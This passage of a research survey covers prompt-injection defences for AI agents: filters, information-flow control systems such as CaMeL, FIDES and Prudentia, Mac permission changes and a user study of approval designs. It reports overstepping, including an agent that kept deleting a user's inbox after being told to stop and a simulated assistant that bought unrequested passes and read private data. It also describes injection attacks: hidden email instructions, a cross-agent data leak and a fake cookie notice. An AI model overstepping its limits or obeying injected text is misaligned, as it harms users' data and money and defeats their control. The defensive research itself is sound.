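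The same researchers tested a text filter, a small DeBERTa-based detector, on AgentDojo with an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 12.0% to 2.3%, but the share of clean tasks the agent completed also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%, even though AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions that a filter could mistake for attacks. With SIEVE, the agent completed 87.6% of clean tasks, and SIEVE let through 0.3% of attacks.

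All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE on AgentLure succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source and the attacker had replaced everything relevant in that source. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting", and the attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE had no original description to compare the new one with, and Liang and colleagues note that even the user might not have recognised the change. The agent would need independent evidence of what the organiser wrote, which a better detector would not provide.

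### When the task changes along the way

AgentDyn tests defences on longer and less predictable work. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, code repositories and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task requires the agent to read at least one helpful instruction written by someone other than the user. The 560 attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in a web page's advertising banner.

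Li and colleagues tested ten defences. These are the results for eight of them with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
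| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

On AgentDyn, the ProtectAI detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but none of the 12 models Li and colleagues ran it with completed more than one of the 60 clean tasks. This appears to be the same DeBERTa detector that let agents complete over half the clean tasks on AgentDojo. The agents in the two tests ran on different models, but the drop is probably mainly because every AgentDyn task depends on the kind of text the detector removes. With PIGuard, whose developers set out to reduce over-blocking, GPT-4o completed only six of the 60 tasks.

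PromptGuard2 rarely interfered when there was no attack, but it missed many attacks and discarded the whole tool result whenever it detected one. Task completion fell to 20.8% as a result. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could plant text that triggers the detector. Saltzer and Schroeder would have counted that denial of use as a security violation.

Controls that depend on an early plan also did badly. Tool Filter removed tools at the start that the agent later needed. Progent revises its permissions as it goes, but with more than 30 tools to choose from, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT checks departures from its plan instead of forbidding them all, and it completed more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner, completed no tasks.

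Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions without a separate filter, had the best balance of security and usability. It completed 55% of clean tasks and followed 9.0% of attacks. It had followed only 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo, so its protection also weakened on the harder tasks.

Some features of AgentDyn make the defences look worse than they might in a product. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without it. A real agent could tell its user that a filter had withheld Bob's email. Some of the helpful instructions also look much like attacks. In one, a friend recommends a discount website and suggests entering the email address of the user's shopping account there. A filter that blocks this message fails the test, though many security teams would want the message blocked.

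The tasks are also less open than Li and colleagues suggest. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark project, sorted the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves undecided and found that 12 leave the action open, 30 leave only details open, and 18 are fully specified. Bias against competing products is unlikely to explain the results, since some AgentDyn researchers also developed PIGuard and DRIFT.

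Strict filters are less useful with newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the clean tasks and followed 0.9% of the standard attacks. The ProtectAI detector could therefore prevent at most about one successful attack per hundred attempts, but with it the model completed none of the clean tasks.

That comparison probably understates the danger, because Li and colleagues consider their standard attacks weak against recent models. When they tailored attacks to each scenario, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, also found that resisting a fixed set of attacks does not show that a model will resist others. Similarly, a filter that stops known attacks may not stop new ones, and attackers have already defeated many filters by adapting to them.

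## Information-flow control in CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia

Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and who may read it. A stranger's email gets the same label whether or not it contains an attack, so the control doesn't depend on recognising hostile instructions, as an input filter does.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia are research systems that use information-flow control. They are designed to rule out certain attacks completely, which no filter can guarantee, but they also restrict agents that nobody is attacking.

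### Labels and two rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which was developed at Microsoft. FIDES uses integrity labels to mark data as trusted or untrusted, and secrecy labels to mark it as public or secret or to list who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. The same rule applies to the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, the system assumes that all of them did.

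Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the paper that introduced Prudentia, consider two rules sufficient for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call only if it chose to do so in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

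An action with consequences, such as a payment, must satisfy the trusted action rule. A tool that sends data out must satisfy only one of the two rules.

Suppose Dana's agent has access to her email and to a budget file that only she and her colleague Omar may read. Victor, a stranger, emails her a message with a hidden instruction to send him the budget. His email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are Dana and Victor. The agent's attempts to send something would then have these results:

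| What the agent tries to do | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Victor the budget because Dana asked, before reading any email | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Send Victor the budget after reading his email | No | No | Refused, or Dana has to approve |
| Send Omar the unopened budget file after reading Victor's email | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Send Omar a summary after reading both the email and the budget | No | No | Refused, or Dana has to approve |

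In the first case, the system treats the disclosure as Dana's own decision. The second case is the attack, which the system stops without anyone noticing the hidden instruction. In the third, Victor could make the agent send Omar a file that Omar doesn't need, but nothing leaks.

The fourth case is a likely false alarm. Only Dana may read both sources, so only she may read the summary, even if it contains nothing from Victor's email. The same caution can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers a user's emails after reading a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales. Another colleague, who isn't yet allowed to know the figures, has asked about them. The labels stop the agent from sending him an answer that draws on the preview.

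### Fixed plans in CaMeL and opened variables in FIDES

Once an agent has read a single untrusted email, its whole context is untrusted, and it can take few actions without approval. CaMeL and FIDES both reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context. They use a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so a hidden instruction can at worst make the quarantined model give a false answer.

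*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program before the agent fetches anything. If Dana asks the agent to send Omar a summary of her three latest emails, the program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends Omar the result. The program can branch, for example to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting. The emails can influence which branch runs, but they can't add a step that the planning model did not write.

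This design can't handle a request to do whatever Bob asks in his latest email, because the planner would have to write the steps before knowing what Bob wants. As one would expect, CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where every task depends on instructions from someone other than the user.

FIDES plans one step at a time. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask the quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted, and the agent then needs approval for most consequential actions. For example, the agent can read an email and work out what the sender wants, but may then need approval to do it.

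FIDES also lets the planner learn from untrusted text without reading it, by asking the quarantined model a question whose answer can only be "yes" or "no", such as whether an email proposes a meeting. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

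### Completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 tasks five times with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks that the researchers judged impossible to plan without seeing what the tools returned.

| Area | No control | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies | Plan depends on data |
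|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Average task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each area, falls from about 82% with no control to about 52% with FIDES. This loss of 30 percentage points matches the upper limit that Kolluri and colleagues give for FIDES and CaMeL together. The limit may therefore reflect FIDES more than CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest.

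Much of the loss occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty working with variables. Even with the policies switched off, FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, the gap was 6.3 points. On the travel tasks, where the policies rarely prevented anything, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised completion with FIDES from 41% to 68%.

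The policies themselves lower FIDES's score by another 4.5 points in office work and 16.2 in Slack. A better model can't recover all of this loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and the policies are designed to prevent that.

With no controls, the ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES reduced this to 21 with the policies off and to none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out none with the policies on, so the policies alone are enough to stop these attacks, and the variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks while the policies are on.

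The result of zero was almost guaranteed, because AgentDojo has no labels of its own and Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The test shows that the policies work with correct labels, but not how often people would label their data correctly.

### Counting interventions

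Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons make secure agents look worse than they are. An unprotected agent completes 82% of the tasks only if it may do anything without asking, which many products don't allow. GitHub Copilot's chat feature in VS Code, for example, runs read-only tools freely but asks before using others. Earlier papers therefore compared secure agents that received no human help with unprotected agents that, in effect, had unlimited approvals.

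The paper proposes two measures for comparing both kinds of agent on equal terms. An intervention is a tool call that the policy does not allow without a person's approval.

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completes.
- **TCR@k** is the number of tasks completed with at most k interventions each, divided by the number of all tasks. TCR@0 counts only tasks that needed no help, while TCR@∞ is the ordinary task completion rate.

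Suppose an agent completes four of five tasks, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fifth after eight blocked calls. Its load is 4. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, and TCR@3 is 80%.

The eight blocked calls don't count, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user would stop an agent that was getting nowhere. In most of the failed runs, they saw the agent repeatedly try forbidden actions. A real user would have to answer at least some of the resulting prompts before giving up, so the load understates the number of interruptions. The load can also rise because an agent completes more tasks.

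The argument is convincing for a bank or hospital that would otherwise require approvals. It is less relevant to developers who have already switched approvals off, because they would complete fewer tasks without saving any time. The comparison also leaves out automated approval, which interrupts people far less often but provides no guarantees.

### Results for Prudentia

Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies. A FIDES planner doesn't get this information, so it may open a variable even when doing so will prevent it from sending a message two steps later. Prudentia's planner must explain why it needs to open a variable and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards before it can open it.

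Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first requests approval before every consequential action. The second adds labels to the first and requests approval only when a call breaks a policy. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without intervention, followed by the total number of interventions on completed tasks.

| Model | Always asks | Labels added | FIDES | Prudentia |
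|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0%; 59.4 | 38.4%; 39.4 | 50.3%; 7.8 | 42.5%; 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3%; 48.2 | 35.5%; 32.4 | 50.1%; 18.8 | 59.1%; 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8%; 48.6 | 42.5%; 34.6 | 53.2%; 36.8 | 59.4%; 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1%; 52.0 | 43.4%; 40.4 | 57.1%; 41.3 | 72.7%; 7.3 |

Adding labels to the first agent doesn't change what it does, so it completes the same tasks. With o3-mini, it needs about a third fewer interventions because actions that the policy already permits no longer require one.

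With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES, and the two completed similar shares of tasks when interventions were unlimited (73.2% and 75.7%). The difference in interventions was largest with GPT-5. But with GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks unaided and needed fewer interventions. Prudentia seems to depend on a model that can take the rules into account when planning, and GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that doesn't reason before answering.

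Prudentia saves few interruptions per task. With o3-mini, it needed about 0.24 interventions per completed task, compared with about 0.8 for the agent that always asks. If the user will answer one prompt per task, Prudentia's completion rate rises from 59.1% to 66.1% and the other agent's from 24.3% to 54.4%, which closes most of the gap. AgentDojo's tasks are short, though, while a coding session can produce 50 prompts or more. Prudentia could therefore save more interruptions in coding, but coding also requires the agent to read far more of the data that Prudentia tries to leave unread.

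Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, an office task cost an average of 1.0 US cent for the ordinary agent with labels, 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not record running times, but with o4-mini these tasks took an average of 3.6 turns for the ordinary agent with labels, 4.4 with FIDES and 7.3 with Prudentia. They had not tried to reduce this overhead. A few cents is probably less than the cost of interrupting an employee, but a user waiting for the answer will notice the extra turns.

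### Endorsing an email or approving ten actions

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which means declaring it trustworthy. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete the list after that single intervention.

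Endorsement wastes the user's time if no consequential action follows. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia's planner only had to report back, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without asking the user. Prudentia needs few interventions partly because its planner can choose between endorsing data and simply opening it.

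The single decision carries more risk than any of the ten it replaces. If an attacker had added an eleventh item to the list, the endorsement would cover that too. With separate approvals, the harmful action would at least appear in its own prompt. But one request to read an email carefully may get more attention than the last of eleven prompts. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this with people.

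They deliberately left out the equivalent for secrecy, which would let a single decision make private data free to share. Whether something should be shared depends on the recipient and the occasion, so they preferred to have the user approve each disclosure.

Even a separate approval can be too broad, as Dongol (2026) shows with small formal models of agents. In one model, Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send her private data to the attacker first. This uses up the approval, so the system blocks Alice's reply. If the approval covers only the exact message she approved, the attacker can learn at most whether the private data is identical to the reply, and only by observing when the message arrives.

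Dongol also proves that an agent with a fixed plan leaks nothing extra through an injected call if, before first reading untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. The proof holds for a wide range of model behaviour, but it assumes each injection causes a single call. The rule would also prevent an agent from replying to an email it has just read.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

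For the AgentDojo comparison, Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would stop every harmful action that reached an approval prompt. The claim that no attack would succeed depends partly on this assumption. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If users did no better, most attacks that led to a prompt would succeed. An organisation can avoid this by blocking every call that would need approval, but then the agent completes only the tasks that TCR@0 counts.

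The systems also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, information-flow control would have labelled the malicious instructions as trusted because an employee had supplied them. The permitted flow rule could have blocked sending the credentials to an outsider, but a policy that requires outgoing data to meet only one of the two rules would have allowed it, because the instructions were labelled as trusted.

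An agent can satisfy both rules and still make a mistake that no attacker caused. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent saw only details such as amounts and dates. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

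Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. An organisation that also uses approvals to catch mistakes would have to keep many of the prompts that Prudentia removes, so its interventions would fall by less than the paper reports.

False information can also reach the user, because the systems treat answers to the user as harmless. In the password task, the inbox contained one email from the service's own address and another from a lookalike address. The agent opened the right one, but neither rule would have stopped it from opening the other and passing on a fraudulent link.

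### Agents that call other agents

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to these systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database.

1. The database agent fetches the records. Its planner never sees them.
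2. The coordinating agent has its quarantined model summarise the records, and its program inserts the summary into a request to the messaging agent.
3. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds an email that sends the applicants' data to the attacker.

Every agent followed its own rules, but the data lost its untrusted label when it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions.

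On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. The attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness, and an attacker who knows about it would probably succeed more often without the fix. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

### Browsers and whole computers

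Information-flow control works best when each tool has a clear meaning. WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Kolluri and colleagues labelled everything users had written as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. Prudentia then hid users' posts from its planner.

Depending on which of four models was used, attacks diverted the ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 29.2% of tests on GitLab and 36.1% to 61.1% on Reddit. No attack diverted Prudentia, and it needed no interventions. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent because the planted instructions could not disrupt its planning.

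However, the tasks were unusually favourable. The agent only had to upvote a post or comment on it, which it could do without reading anything a user had written. The labels also relied on a clear division between the site's content and its users' content, but many websites mix their own buttons with advertisements and material from other companies.

Agents that operate a whole computer are harder to protect. They look at the screen and click on it, and a click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can't judge such an action without knowing what is on the screen. They adapted CaMeL so that the planner writes the whole plan before it sees the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. While the plan runs, a separate model looks at the screen and answers questions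 in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible.

The plans are much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches compared with about 5 and 4, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a complete plan helps them more than it restricts them.

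An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, catches some of these tricks, but both checks can be wrong, so this part of the defence offers no guarantee.

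### Microsoft's experimental versions

Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. Both integrations are experimental. The Copilot one is off by default and has rules for only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub.

GitHub's labels depend on the simple assumptions that content from public repositories is public and untrusted, while content from private repositories is private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post publicly without approval. This stops a known attack in which a stranger's bug report leads an agent to copy private code into a public comment.

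Work that stays within public repositories runs without interruption. In the bug-fixing task, the agent could read a stranger's report and push a fix to a public project without asking for approval. The rule guards against leaks, but it wouldn't stop the report from causing a harmful change to the code. Trusting everything in a private repository is also risky, since employees may paste in text from customers or websites.

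To add another tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write code that passes on the labels, and choose or write a policy. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, the output of an unlabelled tool counts as untrusted and public. Treating it as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public means that if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns passwords, the secrecy rule won't stop the passwords from leaking.

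Developers can first run the system without enforcement and check the log to see what it would have blocked. They can then choose whether a violation blocks the call or produces an approval prompt. Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item normally leaves the rest of the run untrusted, which can cause unnecessary blocks.

The labels could at least make those prompts more informative. An example policy for Microsoft's Teams chat service compares a channel's members with the people allowed to read the message and lists those who would gain access. A user can judge that list without understanding shell commands. In Agent Framework, the prompt so far shows only the tool's name and the label that caused the block.

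## Permissions for people who do not program

An approval prompt that shows a shell command is of little use to someone who can't read one. For office workers, Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, which confines the agent's code whether or not the user understands it. But users still have to decide whether an agent should buy travel insurance or accept a dinner invitation on their behalf, either when the question comes up or through a rule they set in advance.

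### When consumer agents stop to ask

A consumer agent typically works in a browser or on a remote desktop, taking regular screenshots and clicking and typing as a person would. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested nine such agents, including ChatGPT agent and Manus, on tasks from published benchmarks. Most ran from start to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. Some could pause and hand over control, but did so only when they couldn't continue, for example because a site required a login or payment details.

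A pause like that protects the user's money only by accident. If the agent is already logged in to a shop that has the user's card saved, it may never need to pause at the checkout.

Telling an agent to ask first is also unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. Users can depend on a confirmation only if separate software blocks the action until they answer.

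Yan also cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Users often had to choose between approving one action after another and leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer whose reasoning they couldn't see. Anthropic chose automated review when it extended auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

### Apple's changes to Mac permissions

An operating system can block an action regardless of the agent's instructions. On a Mac, however, a single permission can cover many actions. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a description of one setting in macOS 27.2 that lets an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app.

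A separate permission, Full Disk Access, lets an app bypass many of the Mac's privacy protections and read files, emails, messages and browsing history. According to TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers*, Apple introduced the permission largely for backup programs, which need to copy everything.

On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would add controls because some developers were using Full Disk Access "in ways that could put users at risk". TechRadar suspects that the trigger was a report that Meta's Muse agent had accessed a user's messages. A Meta spokesman replied that users had to opt in to both Full Disk Access and the connection to Messages. Even if they did, opting in doesn't show that they understood what they were agreeing to.

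The new controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Apple split the broad setting into one for assistive technology and another, called System & App Protection Override, for apps that control other apps or automate tasks. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describe the main changes.

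| Change | What it allows | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chosen apps | An agent can control Mail but not Messages | The user has to foresee which apps a task needs |
| Access to chosen folders | The user shares one folder instead of the whole disk | The agent can't use a file kept elsewhere |
| Ask every time | The user decides at each use | More prompts |
| Menu bar indicator | The user sees when one app is controlling another | Testers found no way to dismiss it |
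| Fuller warnings | The user sees which data an app could reach | More to read before granting access |

Choosing which apps and folders an agent can use limits the damage it can do, even if the user later stops paying attention. But these permissions are coarse. Permission to control Mail could let an agent send the user's documents to a stranger, much as an allowlist entry covers every function of a site. IBTimes Australia notes that the new controls do not remove the risk of prompt injection.

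Users also have to understand the settings. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, found them confusing, although he develops Mac software. Two different panes use the word "control", and he wasn't sure it meant the same thing in both. One button opens a large dialog with many red OK buttons and a message that the app can control the entire Mac. The dialog also appeared to grant Full Disk Access, but apparently it did not. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability predicts that users will make mistakes with settings like these.

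Some users objected to the interruptions. Tsai quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, and Apple had responded with "new scary alerts". He couldn't leave his Mac unattended to build iPhone apps, even though it had no data to protect. By the day after the test version appeared, the news site 9to5Mac had published a way to hide the new indicator. These early reactions to unfinished software come from unusually technical users.

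Apps that already have broad access keep it. This spares users many new prompts, but people who have granted too much access are no safer until they review their settings. Developers of backup programs and assistive tools can apply to keep the old behaviour for new installations. appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da* describes a third test version, and IBTimes Australia expects the public release in December.

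### An experiment with 113 people

Apple now offers users both a limit set in advance and a prompt at each use. In August 2026, Yan compared similar choices in a study of 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which covered an inbox and calendar, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The study, including questions before and after the task, took about 11 minutes on average.

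The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. All participants saw the same plain descriptions, which gave the amount, recipient or data involved. They used one of three designs:

- **Approve every action:** 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
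- **Automated review:** a model had decided beforehand which actions fitted the request. Eight ran automatically, and 44 people decided on the other ten.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The choices were to do it automatically, to ask first, or never to do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

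| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but they blocked the least overreach of the three designs. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three, so the other two groups were not simply refusing everything.

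After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was too small. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones. But the gaps were slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the extra recruitment doesn't explain the result. However, that sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

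The automated review referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, along with three necessary actions. Refusing these ten actions outright would have blocked all the overreach but also more than a quarter of the necessary actions. Participants instead approved 142 of the 308 overreach requests they received. Anthropic's experiment with coding testers left open what happens when people can overrule an automated approver, and in this study they often overruled it wrongly.

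Those participants had also heard that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and seven of their ten prompts concerned overreach. They still refused slightly less of the overreach than people who answered 18 prompts, so removing routine prompts did not by itself make people stricter about the rest.

It didn't save much time either. People who approved everything answered eight more prompts than those with automated review but took only 22 seconds longer, or about three seconds for each extra prompt. Setting the four rules took about 31 seconds on average, which offset most of the time the rules saved. The rules might save more over weeks of use, since people set them only once. On a second day like this one, people with the same rules would spend about 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 for those who approve everything.

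### Why the standing rules let more through

People who wrote standing rules mostly declined to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person) then went as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
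|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so it is unsurprising that the rules did no better than approving every action, but it is surprising that they did worse. Participants with rules blocked only 39.6% of overreach because they said yes more often when the assistant asked, in 67% of cases compared with 40% for people who saw every action. If they had approved overreach as often as that group, they would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did.

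The difference appeared for all seven actions. For example, 74% of the people the assistant asked let it read their private messages, compared with 35% of the people who approved every action. For a public post saying that the user was travelling, the shares were 48% and 21%.

Part of the difference in approval rates could come from who was asked. Someone who wanted to keep the assistant out of private messages could choose "never", so their refusals would be missing from the 199 prompts. But the total of 97 blocked actions is still low, even though it includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan could not determine why people approved so often. They may have taken each prompt as a sign that the assistant was obeying their rules and therefore behaving well, but the experiment didn't test this.

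The categories were also too broad for firm rules. A ban on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass and the travel insurance. If a participant had chosen "never" for all four categories, the assistant could have completed only five of the 11 necessary actions. Choosing "ask" was sensible where a category mixed wanted and unwanted actions.

That doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet just 10 of the 35 participants chose it and 23 chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never" there and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach. But participants didn't know what would come up that day, and a permanent ban on reading private data could easily get in the way of a later request.

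Even people with firm views often did not turn them into rules. Before the task, each participant judged two examples in every category. In 22 cases, someone in the standing rules group answered "automatically" or "never" to both examples, but only half of those answers became the matching rule. Participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or paid less attention.

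Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. A company that chose between these designs from customer ratings alone could therefore pick the one that let through the most overreach.

Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would prompt them for approval. The assistant could also propose narrower rules based on past approvals, such as allowing messages to one colleague. This would settle more decisions in advance, but it relies on those approvals being sound. Participants with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, so a system that learned from their answers could permit overreach permanently. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

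Standing rules also require software to recognise what each tool does. In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to a category by hand, but a product would have to categorise tools from many developers. Yan therefore tested a model that classified tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. When the model classified the ten most difficult tools again, it gave half of them different labels. A dishonest developer could also write a misleading description, a case Yan did not test.

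Yan was the only author and worked without institutional funding. The assistant couldn't spend participants' money or read their real messages, so participants had little to lose by clicking "allow". People might be stricter if their own bank accounts were at risk, or they might grow careless after months of prompts. The experiment is good evidence that writing rules doesn't automatically give people more protection, but the exact percentages may not apply to real products.

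### Comparison with the coding testers

People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's coding testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two experiments gave participants very different tasks, so these results don't show that people who don't program are better reviewers.

Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were overreach, so someone who approved each action without thinking would soon have seen something odd. Each coding tester, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session of ordinary ones. Real agents overreach much less often than this simulated assistant did, so people would probably catch a smaller share of overreaching actions in practice.

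The questions before the task may also have alerted participants. One was whether an assistant should buy an optional add-on or pass that the user hadn't requested, and the assistant later tried to buy a lounge pass. Participants were also told to make decisions as though supervising a new assistant. The coding testers, by contrast, didn't know their approvals were being studied, and they had other work to finish.

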